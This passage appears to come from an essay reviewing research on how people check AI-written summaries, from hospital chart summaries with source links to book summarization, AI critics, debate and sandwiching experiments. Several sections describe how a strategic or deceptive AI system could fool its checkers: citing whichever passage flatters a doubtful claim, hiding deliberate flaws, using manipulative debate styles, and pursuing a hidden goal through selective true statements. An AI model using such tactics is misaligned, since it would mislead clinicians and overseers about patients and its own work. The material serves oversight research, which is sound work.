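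Which system chooses the links also matters. In the click-to-inspect interface, the summarizing system identifies the note and a separate model picks the sentence. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), the model that wrote the summary also wrote the references, which gave the type and date of each source note. That seems fine for a summarizer that makes ordinary mistakes, but it would be much riskier with a strategic system, which could cite whichever passage made a doubtful claim look best. Having separate software choose the passages would make this harder, though a system that knew the matching rule could still word its claims to fit it.

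### Why links miss omissions

When a summary omits something, the clinician has no link to click. In the amoxicillin example, the summary leaves out the referral for allergy testing, which the clinician might see only by luck after clicking on the allergy. Mukundan and colleagues point out that omitting a pending investigation can make an open question look settled.

In a long chart, a reader who follows the links is also unlikely to find omitted information by luck. At 15 words per sentence, the median emergency patient's 58,662-word chart has about 3,900 sentences. A 15-sentence summary with one link per sentence leads to at most 15 of them, or less than 0.4% of the chart.

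If the matching were run in reverse, to list every chart sentence with no close match in the summary, somebody would still have to decide which of those sentences matter, and that was the original difficulty. Summaries are meant to leave things out, so the list would include nearly the whole chart.

A checklist works better because it makes some omissions visible as gaps. Before summarizing the charts of patients with heart failure, Verma and colleagues listed what a summary should contain, including past heart procedures, use of diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) and how well the heart pumps. The model extracted these items from each note and then wrote the summary from the extracts. But whoever writes the list has to anticipate what will matter, and a patient admitted for heart failure may have a more important problem that isn't on it.

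Claims of absence are also hard to verify. If a summary reports no reason to avoid a particular drug, no single sentence in the chart supports that claim, so there is nothing useful to link to. The clinician has to trust that the software searched everything, but in this study Verma and colleagues gave the model only a selection of recent notes. They left out records from other health systems and laboratory results that did not appear in the notes.

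The physicians in the study seem to have been appropriately cautious. They could answer questions about each patient from the summary alone or check the chart as well. They relied on the summary alone for 82.7% of questions about past heart procedures, but for only 27.6% of questions about reasons not to give ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that it is easier to confirm that something is in the record than to trust that it is missing. This is encouraging, because the physicians were most careful where references would have helped least. But the questionnaire asked them directly about ACE inhibitors, and a clinician reading a summary on a ward would not get that reminder.

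### Whether clinicians use the links

Verma and colleagues also measured whether the summaries saved time. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, sometimes with the chart alone and sometimes with the summary as well. They took an average of 10.30 minutes with the chart alone and 9.45 with the summary, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accuracy was about the same, at 88.1% and 86.7%. Afterwards, seven of the eight physicians said the summaries would save them time.

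Eight physicians are too few to detect a modest effect, so summaries may still save time. Physicians who relied more on the summary finished faster, but physicians differ in how thoroughly they check, and those who check less would probably be faster with or without a summary.

A more informative result for oversight is that physicians who had a summary used nothing else for 69.5% of the questions. They were told to report using the chart if they consulted it at any point to verify the summary, so by their own account they verified at most about three answers in ten. Answers from the summary were about as accurate as answers from the chart, but the physicians chose when to trust the summary and may have done so on the easier questions. The summary's references were at the bottom and not clickable, and some physicians asked for a version that showed the source on hover.

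Clickable links should increase checking, but it isn't clear by how much. In the study that introduced the click-to-inspect interface, 46 clinicians, including medical students, tried it on two invented charts in sessions of about 30 minutes. They gave it an average usability score of 86.25 out of 100. One participant said that seeing the exact line in the note "makes it much easier to trust the summary". Greater trust is good if the summary is accurate, but a link could also reassure clinicians who never click it.

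The researchers did not measure how many errors participants found or how long verification took, so they say the study can't show whether links help clinicians catch errors. They recorded the sessions on video but did not report how many links each participant opened. Their affiliations include Abstractive Health, a company that develops AI summaries of medical records, so they had an interest in a favourable result. A more convincing test would plant errors in the summaries, give clinicians some summaries with links and some without, and record the errors they find and the links they open.

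*Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* followed 22 clinicians who used a summarizing tool in ordinary outpatient work in New York. Among the 17 with complete data, average record review time fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds per visit, a change that was not statistically significant. The clinicians who had spent the longest reviewing records before using the tool saved 49 seconds on average. The study had no comparison group, so this may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Five of the 22 clinicians said they sometimes skipped the full notes because of the summary.

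The feedback form in that study had an option for references that did not match the summary, and nobody selected it for any of the 444 summaries. This is weak evidence that the references were right, because a clinician has to open a reference to discover a mismatch, and the study does not report how often anyone did.

### When the chart is wrong or incomplete

A source link can show that a statement is in the chart, but not that it is true. If a clinician mistakenly wrote "drug allergy" instead of "possible drug reaction", a summary that repeated the error would match the note, and the link would appear to confirm it. Clinicians also often paste text from earlier notes into new ones, so a checker might find the same allergy in ten notes and count them as ten pieces of evidence, when nine are copies of the first. Some physicians in Verma and colleagues' study asked for the summaries to show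 who wrote each piece of information, which would help readers judge its reliability.

The same study suggests that the chart is an imperfect reference. Two members of the research team spent as long as they needed with each chart to produce the correct answers. Practising physicians with access to the same chart matched those answers only about 88% of the time. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of piecing together records that often contain outdated or duplicated information. Some questions had no single right answer. The researchers sometimes had to accept several values for a patient's "dry weight", their weight without excess fluid.

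Human reviewers also make mistakes about charts. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* cites a project in which a language model extracted information for hospital quality reports and agreed with human reviewers 90% of the time. The researchers attributed 4 of the 10 disagreements to human error. In the New York study, some of the inaccuracies clinicians reported in summaries were correct information they had overlooked. Researchers who score checkers against a reference will count some of the reference's errors as the checkers' errors, which could become a serious problem with AI systems more accurate than the people who compiled the reference.

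Some of the information that a checker needs may never have reached the chart. In the case of the unexplained painkillers and anticonvulsant, the missing information was the reasoning behind the treatment. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* found a similar problem in online discussions about sending patients home. One case manager described judging whether a patient was ready by reading the chart, assessing the patient at the bedside, and talking to nurses, families, therapists and physicians. A clinician who checked every link in a perfect summary of the chart would still miss most of that.

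The chart also can't show which omitted information belonged in the summary, and clinicians disagree about that. In the New York study, 19.3% of the summaries were marked in feedback as too short or missing important information, and 18.0% as too long or containing irrelevant information. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* notes that an emergency physician and a family doctor need different things from the same chart.

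Raters in the Dutch study agreed less about the completeness of the AI summaries than about their correctness (0.74 against 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The residents who checked the GPT-4 emergency summaries initially agreed about omissions 91.9% of the time. If they counted agreement separately for each section of each summary, they could have reached that figure while often disagreeing about the few sections with omissions, because most sections had none.

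### Who has the time and authority to check

Even with good links and a reliable chart, the person an organisation expects to verify and correct an AI's output may lack the time, knowledge or authority to do so effectively. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* calls this situation *oversight asymmetry*. To diagnose it, one compares the reviewer's responsibility with the difficulty of the checking and with the reviewer's access to information, available time and power to act on a problem. A serious shortage of any one of these last three can be enough to create the asymmetry.

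Neither an AI error nor a complaint about workload is enough to show oversight asymmetry. A clinician with a great deal of responsibility does not face this asymmetry if the checking is manageable and they have what they need to do it. The same task could therefore be reasonable in a quiet clinic and unreasonable in a crowded emergency department.

On this account, source links help only a reviewer who already has enough expertise, time and authority. In the allergy example, a link takes the clinician straight to "possible drug reaction", but it does not show whether the patient ever had the allergy test or give the clinician time to phone the other hospital. The clinician can correct this summary but probably can't change the software that turned a possibility into a diagnosis, so the next clinician will face the same kind of error.

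The concept is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers analysed 64 public Reddit threads. Of these, 49 contributed to the findings, but only four were central to the findings about checking AI-written documents. Posts like these can't establish how common the problem is. Many of the other threads were about newborns going home from hospital, a setting where the researchers say they did not observe AI.

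Atiku, who also led the Reddit study, found that official documents on AI scribes don't agree on what clinicians should check for. An Australian safety body warns about invented diagnoses and about confusing "medication" with "mediation". A Welsh health board warns about reversals of "does" and "does not". NHS England lists relying too much on the tool among the risks. Atiku recommends that future guidance define a reasonable standard of verification and protect time for it. Atiku coded the documents alone, so these findings are one researcher's reading.

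A testing report from the south-west of England found errors in the summaries of every product tested. It also found that suppliers' accuracy changed as they updated their software. A hospital that had measured its clinicians' checking would therefore need to repeat the measurement after an update, since the errors might have changed.

Ontario's privacy commissioner expects scribe software to flag text that nobody has reviewed and to prevent its disclosure until somebody has. This makes it harder to skip the review altogether, but a clinician could still approve the text without reading it. Counting edits would not reliably reveal this, as the experiment with patient messages showed. A record of which source links clinicians opened would be more informative, although a clinician can open a link without reading the note carefully.

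## Book summaries and passages the checker has not read

A clinician who doubts a summary can open the chart, though there is rarely time to read much of it. AI safety researchers have tested harder versions of this task, in which the checker has not read the source or cannot see it at all. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure how often the checkers were right. The best-known of these experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced. Newer experiments with human judges have had less encouraging results.

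### Summarizing a book in pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, and the labelers who wrote and judged summaries took over 12 hours on average to read one. Because judging many whole-book summaries would have been very expensive, the researchers split the work into pieces.

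1. Software cuts the book into about 200 sections of roughly 450 words.
2. The model summarizes each section. It also sees its own summaries of earlier sections, as many as will fit.
3. Software joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries into one text, and the model summarizes that.
4. The process repeats until one summary of the whole book remains, usually after three rounds of joining.

A person can judge any one of these summaries within minutes. The labelers compared summaries of the same text and picked the better one, and the researchers trained the model on those choices.

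The researchers had labelers read 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the whole-book summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than human-written summaries. They also scored well below the summaries of individual pieces, so someone who saw only the scores for the pieces would have overrated the final product.

### What checking the pieces misses

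This is partly because Wu and colleagues asked labelers to judge each summary only against the text the model had summarized. After the first step, that text consists of the model's own summaries, so a labeler at a higher level would count an earlier mistake as accurate if the new summary repeated it faithfully.

One such mistake came from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage somebody asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The model had only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler with the same passage could easily have agreed, and everyone working on the higher-level summaries would have read about a proposal.

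Omissions build up in a similar way. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping an important detail, the detail has only about a 66% chance of surviving four levels of summary (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Some omissions aren't a mistake at any level of summary. In a mystery, an early detail may matter only because of something that happens 200 pages later. Wu and colleagues also mention small hints of love or resentment, each too minor for a chapter summary, that add up to a main theme of the book. A labeler would be right to approve a chapter summary that left out one of these hints.

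Charts have the same problem. The median emergency patient's chart is a little over half the length of one of these books, but it is spread over hundreds of notes. Suppose a man's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, was 15.5 grams per decilitre in 2022, 14.6 in 2024 and 13.7 in 2026. Each result is within the normal range, so a good summary of any one year could leave it out. Together they show a steady fall, which can be a sign of slow bleeding from bowel cancer. A clinician who checked each year's summary against that year's notes would approve all of them. Source links wouldn't help much, since each would lead to a normal result.

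Charts are easier to summarise than novels in one respect. Clinicians know in advance that certain measurements matter, but nobody can list in advance the details that will matter in a mystery. A checklist like the one Verma and colleagues used for heart failure would keep the haemoglobin trend in the summary if it included haemoglobin.

Wu and colleagues thought that letting labelers consult the original text might have reduced the build-up of errors. They didn't try it, partly because their models could read only about 1,500 words at once. Newer models can read far more, so they have less need to work in pieces, but the people checking them still need to. Training a model on judgments of separate pieces gives it little incentive to avoid errors that appear only when the pieces are combined.

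### AI critics, honest flaws and deliberate ones

Several of the same researchers then tried another way to help the checker. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write critiques, short comments that each point out a flaw in a summary, because people may find it easier to confirm a flaw than to notice one.

Labelers received a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words and a summary of one topic in it, and wrote down every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model. They had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. The summaries came from the model, from a person doing an honest job, and from the same person deliberately including a flaw that would be hard to detect.

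Labelers found about 50% more flaws overall when they had the critiques. In summaries written by the model, labelers working alone found a flaw in 54% of cases, and labelers with critiques found one in 78%. With critiques, the average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but labelers also found more of the serious ones.

The summaries written to mislead are a stricter test, because their writers had recorded the flaw they intended. Labelers found that flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The paper's introduction gives this as 50% more often, but the increase is two thirds. Critiques clearly helped, but labelers who had them still missed more than half of the deliberate flaws, even with the source text and no time limit.

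The experiment can't establish whether deliberate flaws are harder to find than unintentional ones. Nobody knows how many flaws the honest summaries contained, so there is no miss rate to compare with the 55% for misleading summaries. Independent experts would have needed to list those flaws first.

Labelers might also have accepted bad critiques, which would make the gains look larger than they were. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to judge every flaw that labelers reported. They considered 71% of the flaws valid when labelers had assistance and 73% when they did not, so assistance did not noticeably lower the quality of the reports. It also didn't make the task much longer.

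The most useful finding for chart summaries is that most of the model's critiques concerned missing information, which source links don't reveal. But the model had only a few pages to read in this experiment, and critiquing a summary of several hundred notes would be much harder.

A critic is less reassuring if the summarizer might be strategic. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to both summarize and critique, so that the critic could recognise any mistake that the summarizer could. But the model was sometimes better at judging that a summary had a flaw than at explaining the flaw to a person, and this gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models. Even an honest critic therefore leaves some problems unexplained, so a checker would have trouble telling it apart from a strategic critic, which could choose which problems to leave out.

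### Debate over a story the judge cannot read

One response is to give the critic an opponent. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in short statements while a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Suppose one system claims that a patient has never reacted badly to penicillin. A judge would have to read the whole chart to confirm this, but the other system could refute it by quoting one note that records a reaction.

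Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory. With two perfect debaters, a judge who can solve only problems in P could settle any question in PSPACE. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents tried to convince it. The theory assumes that debaters never miss a good argument, but real systems sometimes do.

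Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with human judges. Each question was about a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words and had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of a language model read the story, and each argued for a different answer over three rounds of up to 150 words. The judges never saw the story. Software marked the debaters' quotations as verified if they exactly matched the text, and judges were told to trust only those.

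For comparison, some judges had a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Judges | Question and answers only | One adviser | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89%, from an earlier study |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

People who judged a debate about a story they had never seen did almost as well as people who had read it. The 89% is probably too low for a fair comparison, because Khan and colleagues kept only the questions that every careful reader had answered correctly. They also trained 30 people as judges and kept only the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations.

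A clinical summary resembles the single adviser more than the debate, since the clinician gets one undisputed account. This matters more as models become more persuasive. When Khan and colleagues selected the arguments that judges were most likely to accept, model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with an adviser. More persuasive debaters gained more when they defended the right answer, while more persuasive advisers gained more when they defended the wrong one.

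The judges' confidence was also a guide to their accuracy. In debates, human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. A hospital could similarly send low-confidence cases to someone with time to read the chart.

Verified quotations were essential to the design. Without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. But an exact match shows only that the words are in the text. If a note contains "possible drug reaction", the shorter quotation "drug reaction" would pass. The opponent could respond by quoting the full phrase, which makes this check better than a source link that nobody clicks. But the opponent would have to notice the missing word and use part of its 150 words to point it out.

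Khan and colleagues acknowledge limits to their findings. The judges' only disadvantage was having less information than the debaters, while future systems may also reason better than those who judge them. The debaters were models that developers had already trained towards honesty, so the experiment doesn't show how debate works with a model that tries to deceive.

### Newer experiments with human judges

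Debate had a mixed record before this experiment. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a 2023 study found that debate worked when the debaters were skilled humans but not when they were GPT-4. When models argued about computer code before judges who couldn't program, the results were mostly negative.

Debate's success with hidden stories may also come partly from debaters helping the judge find evidence, and not only from good judging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which debate's advantage shrank when the judge could see the passage, which suggests this explanation. Help with finding evidence would be enough to make debate useful to clinicians, because much of their problem is finding the right note among hundreds. These results are weaker evidence about superhuman systems, where a judge might have every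 relevant passage and still not understand it.

Other recent experiments used no hidden passage and asked about the real world. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. With debate, these judges were right 70.1% of the time, and language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

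Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people in total. They asked about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and reading the debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges who dealt with a single adviser did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

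That is a real improvement, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant. Groups did better than individuals, reaching 65.3% when the researchers combined members' answers by weighted voting.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker model gave inconsistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. A hospital using one model to judge arguments about another model's summary would have to test that particular judge.

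*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) again used texts that the judge hadn't read, in this case four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both were instructed to keep to the facts of the story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

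The manipulative style moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of participants could tell which side had been manipulative, and they were less likely to choose that side. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. Liu and colleagues had also told the models to use these tactics, so the experiment doesn't show that models would learn them in training.

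Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story. The two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier.

Overall, Liu's judges did little better than chance, far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Khan's judges had weeks of practice and verified quotations, while Liu's judges each saw one debate, about a mystery in which the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed. These differences could explain the gap. The 88% therefore seems to depend on favourable conditions, and conditions on a ward are probably closer to Liu's than to Khan's.

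Accuracy may also be the wrong measure for a system that could deceive. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes measuring how strongly an oversight method favours truth-telling over deception. A style that helps the right and wrong sides equally might leave average accuracy almost unchanged while making deception more rewarding.

### Misleading with true statements

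A debater doesn't need bad arguments to influence a judge, because it can also choose which true things to mention. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse this possibility mathematically. They ran no experiment with people or with language models. They describe an agent that pursues two goals at once:

*U* = Φ + λΨ

Here Φ measures how well the agent does its official task, such as winning the debate, Ψ measures how far it achieves a hidden goal, and λ sets how much the hidden goal counts. The agent must also keep Φ above an acceptable level. If there are many ways to do the task well, it can choose the one that best serves the hidden goal, and checking only its task performance will reveal nothing wrong.

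Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is unsafe by choosing evidence that also suggests the owners neglected its maintenance. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but may also form a view about blame that nobody debated.

The same thing could happen in a chart summary. Suppose four notes show that a patient's diabetes is poorly controlled. Three mention that the pharmacy ran out of insulin, and one mentions that the patient forgot a dose. A summarizer that cites one of the notes at random will mention the pharmacy three times out of four. A summarizer that always cites the note about the forgotten dose is just as accurate about the diabetes, but the next doctor may conclude that the patient is careless.

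A source link might not help, because it would lead to a real note that supports the statement. A debate might not help either, because an opponent arguing that the diabetes is well controlled has no reason to mention the pharmacy shortage, which is also evidence of poor control.

Holland and colleagues prove something narrower than these examples suggest. They study a formal kind of debate in which one agent reports a probability at each step of a long computation, and its opponent can challenge any report that is too far off. The first agent shifts every report slightly, up or down depending on some hidden fact. If the shifts are small enough, they hardly affect its chance of winning, but over many rounds they can reveal a great deal about the hidden fact to anyone who reads the record. The theorems concern how much information the record contains, so they don't show that a human judge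 would believe something false.

They also suggest a partial remedy, letting the opponent challenge a run of reports that all lean the same way, even if each one is acceptable by itself. This makes persistent small shifts much easier to catch but gives the judge more work.

A hospital could do something similar by comparing omissions across several hundred summaries. If the summaries regularly left out delays that the hospital had caused, the pattern would show even though each omission was defensible. The pattern could come from ordinary training data rather than a hidden goal, but the summaries would misrepresent patients either way. Someone would have to think of looking for the pattern, though, and would need a record of what the summaries had left out.

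## Answers beyond the checker's knowledge

People who judged debates about stories they hadn't read could have answered the questions by reading the stories. Checking is harder when the checker doesn't know the subject, because reading the text may not help. Researchers have studied this harder case with models that made ordinary mistakes and weren't trying to mislead, so the difficulty in their experiments comes from the gap in knowledge.

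### Lay people with a model that knows more

Bowman and colleagues tested a design called *sandwiching*, in which the model knows more than the participants but less than experts. An answer key replaced the experts who would normally mark the results.

Participants answered multiple-choice questions with four options each, first with a chatbot's help and then, on different questions, without it. One set of questions came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants could not read in full within the five-minute limit.

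| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method of prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Estimate for experts or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model outscored both the model alone and people alone by about ten points or more. Several said it helped to reset the chat and ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question, because inconsistent replies showed where the model was uncertain.

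These results come from only four people per task. Each task began with five, but Bowman and colleagues dropped the best participant from each (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the story questions without help) because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody overseeing a superhuman system could count on.

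Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on the exam questions. When the combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims because they knew too little to question them.

### Seeing the case for both answers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people still beat the model when they have little knowledge of their own to contribute. The study gave 192 people recruited online four hard questions each, with two possible answers per question. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's direct answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

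Each question went as follows.

1. The participant chose an answer and gave a probability that it was right.
2. Half of the participants read two arguments written by a language model, one for each answer.
3. Everyone questioned the model in an open chat. They could not search the web.
4. The participant gave a final answer and probability.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Before the chat | 55% |
| After the chat | 69% |
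| After reading both arguments, then the chat | 73% |
| Accepting the model's direct answer every time | 75% |

Talking to the model made people more accurate, but they would have done slightly better by accepting its answers. Final accuracy across both groups was 71%, significantly below the model's 75%. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Telling some participants that they could earn a £6 bonus made no difference either.

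The arguments did help on the questions that the model got wrong, where participants who had read both sides were more accurate. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but it fits another of their results. They measured how far people moved towards the model's answer in *log-odds*:

*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

*L* is the natural log-odds of *p*, the probability that a person gives to the model's answer. On average, *L* rose by 1.60 among people who only had the chat and by 1.07 among people who had also read both arguments. A person who began at 50% would end at about 83% after the first increase and 74% after the second.

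Since the model was usually right, people who had read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall because of this extra doubt. Whether the doubt is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A clinician might accept some needless doubt about correct advice to catch more of the advice that would harm a patient.

The researchers also read the conversations in which people ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. There were 72 of these, out of 192 questions the model had got wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Others involved apparent mistakes in entering the answer, one person who consulted an outside source, one who already knew the answer, and six who had learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the 192, people found contradictions in the model's claims or worked out the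 answer by questioning it carefully.

Even questioning the model may stop exposing its errors, because a model that is wrong but consistent leaves no contradictions to find. Recchia and colleagues expect that a competently deceptive model would leave none either.

### Searching the web

Participants in that experiment spent a median of about seven minutes per question and could not look anything up. Recchia and colleagues removed both limits in a second study. They paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on much the same subjects. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of research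 questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

The group with the list got 73% right, and the group without it got 74%. After about 16 hours of research each, people were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer without reading it.

The list may have failed because it was weak. Experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to help a layperson. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse than those without it. That difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who earned $15 for each correct answer to most questions. However, Recchia and colleagues also changed some instructions between the two rounds.

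More worrying for oversight, looking things up made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements. Someone who looks up three of them and finds them correct may trust the conclusion more, although the mistake is in a statement they didn't check.

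The rise in confidence is sometimes reasonable. If a source is right three times in four, finding support for some of its claims is a reason to trust it a little more. Participants also moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so their research gave them some information, but it did not raise their accuracy above the model's.

Another ten people researched the same questions with no AI answer and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58.3%. The AI's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, but ten people are too few to establish this, and they were not randomly assigned.

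A hospital could test that interpretation cheaply by asking some clinicians to write down what they expect to find in a chart before they open the summary. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people and AI did worse together when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem. Hiding the answer may not fully prevent this effect. Recchia and colleagues warn that evaluators can often guess what a model would conclude, especially if they already think it is very capable, and that the guess can bias them in the same way.

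### What the checker knows and the model does not

These results look inconsistent with Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people with a model clearly beat the model alone. Recchia and colleagues obtained the data from that experiment and found what is probably part of the explanation. On the exam questions, participants whose final answer was right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those whose final answer was wrong. A repeat of the experiment showed a larger gap, 3.6 compared with 5.8. If questioning the model had produced the gains, one would expect longer conversations to have led to correct answers more often.

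The pattern suggests a simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer to the rest. Suppose they know a share *k* of the answers and the model is right on a share *m* of the others. Their accuracy is then

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*

If the model does as well on the questions people know as on the others, people outscore it by *k*(1 − *m*) without judging any of its answers.

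This fits the exam results surprisingly well. People alone scored 57.2% with four options per question, which is what they would get if they knew about 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. The model also scored 57.2% when asked directly. The formula gives 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, and people with the model's help scored 75.4%. The match may be partly luck, because knowledge comes in degrees and questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too.

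The same calculation for the story questions gives about 72%, while people with the model scored 76.8%, so they may have done something more useful than defer to it. Participants said they asked the model for quotations and then looked for them in the story. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on this task.

The link between conversation length and accuracy on the exam questions is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people probably talk for longer about questions they find hard. Longer conversations could therefore be associated with wrong answers even if the conversations helped. Recchia and colleagues claim only that people's own knowledge "likely contributed" to the earlier success.

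If it did, the advantage will shrink as models improve. With *k* at 43%, a person gains about 18 points over a model that is right 57% of the time, but about 2 points over one that is right 95% of the time. The gain falls to zero if the model can answer everything the person can.

A physician who has treated a patient for ten years can check a summary of that patient's chart against memory. They may remember that the "drug allergy" was only a suspicion, or notice that the summary leaves out last winter's fall. An emergency physician who first meets the patient through the summary knows medicine just as well but nothing about this patient's history. They can spot a dose that makes no sense, but they can't tell a plausible false statement about the past from a true one. The emergency physicians in Seoul had already written up the same patients, so their position was closer to the first physician's.

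Some of what the first physician knows never entered the chart, such as how the patient looked a month ago or which tablets the patient admits to skipping. A better summarizer cannot learn this by reading more notes. This knowledge is a more durable advantage than knowing the answers to exam questions, which a better model can learn from books, so it would make sense to send a summary to a clinician who knows the patient whenever there is one. Few people who oversee a superhuman system will have a similar advantage, because most of what they know about the subject will be written down somewhere the system can read.

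A broader review had similar results. According to Recchia and colleagues, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, though the 2022 and 2023 studies showed no overall effect. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Working together also tended to hurt performance when the task was to make a decision and improve it when the task was to create something. Checking an AI's output is a decision, and a superhuman system is by definition better than the person, so both findings are unfavourable to human checkers. But they are averages across very different tasks, and they do not rule out a better method of checking.

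### 722 manuscripts that hardly anyone has read

In all of these experiments, the researchers had an answer key. Open problems in mathematics have none, but mathematicians can check some answers without understanding them.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result used about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

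Mathematicians could not keep up with the manuscripts. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, was overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through thirty manuscripts in his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him, and that only one had a computer-checked proof.

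Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. A badly written proof may still be correct, but mathematicians can't check it in the usual way, by reading it.

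### What a Lean check settles

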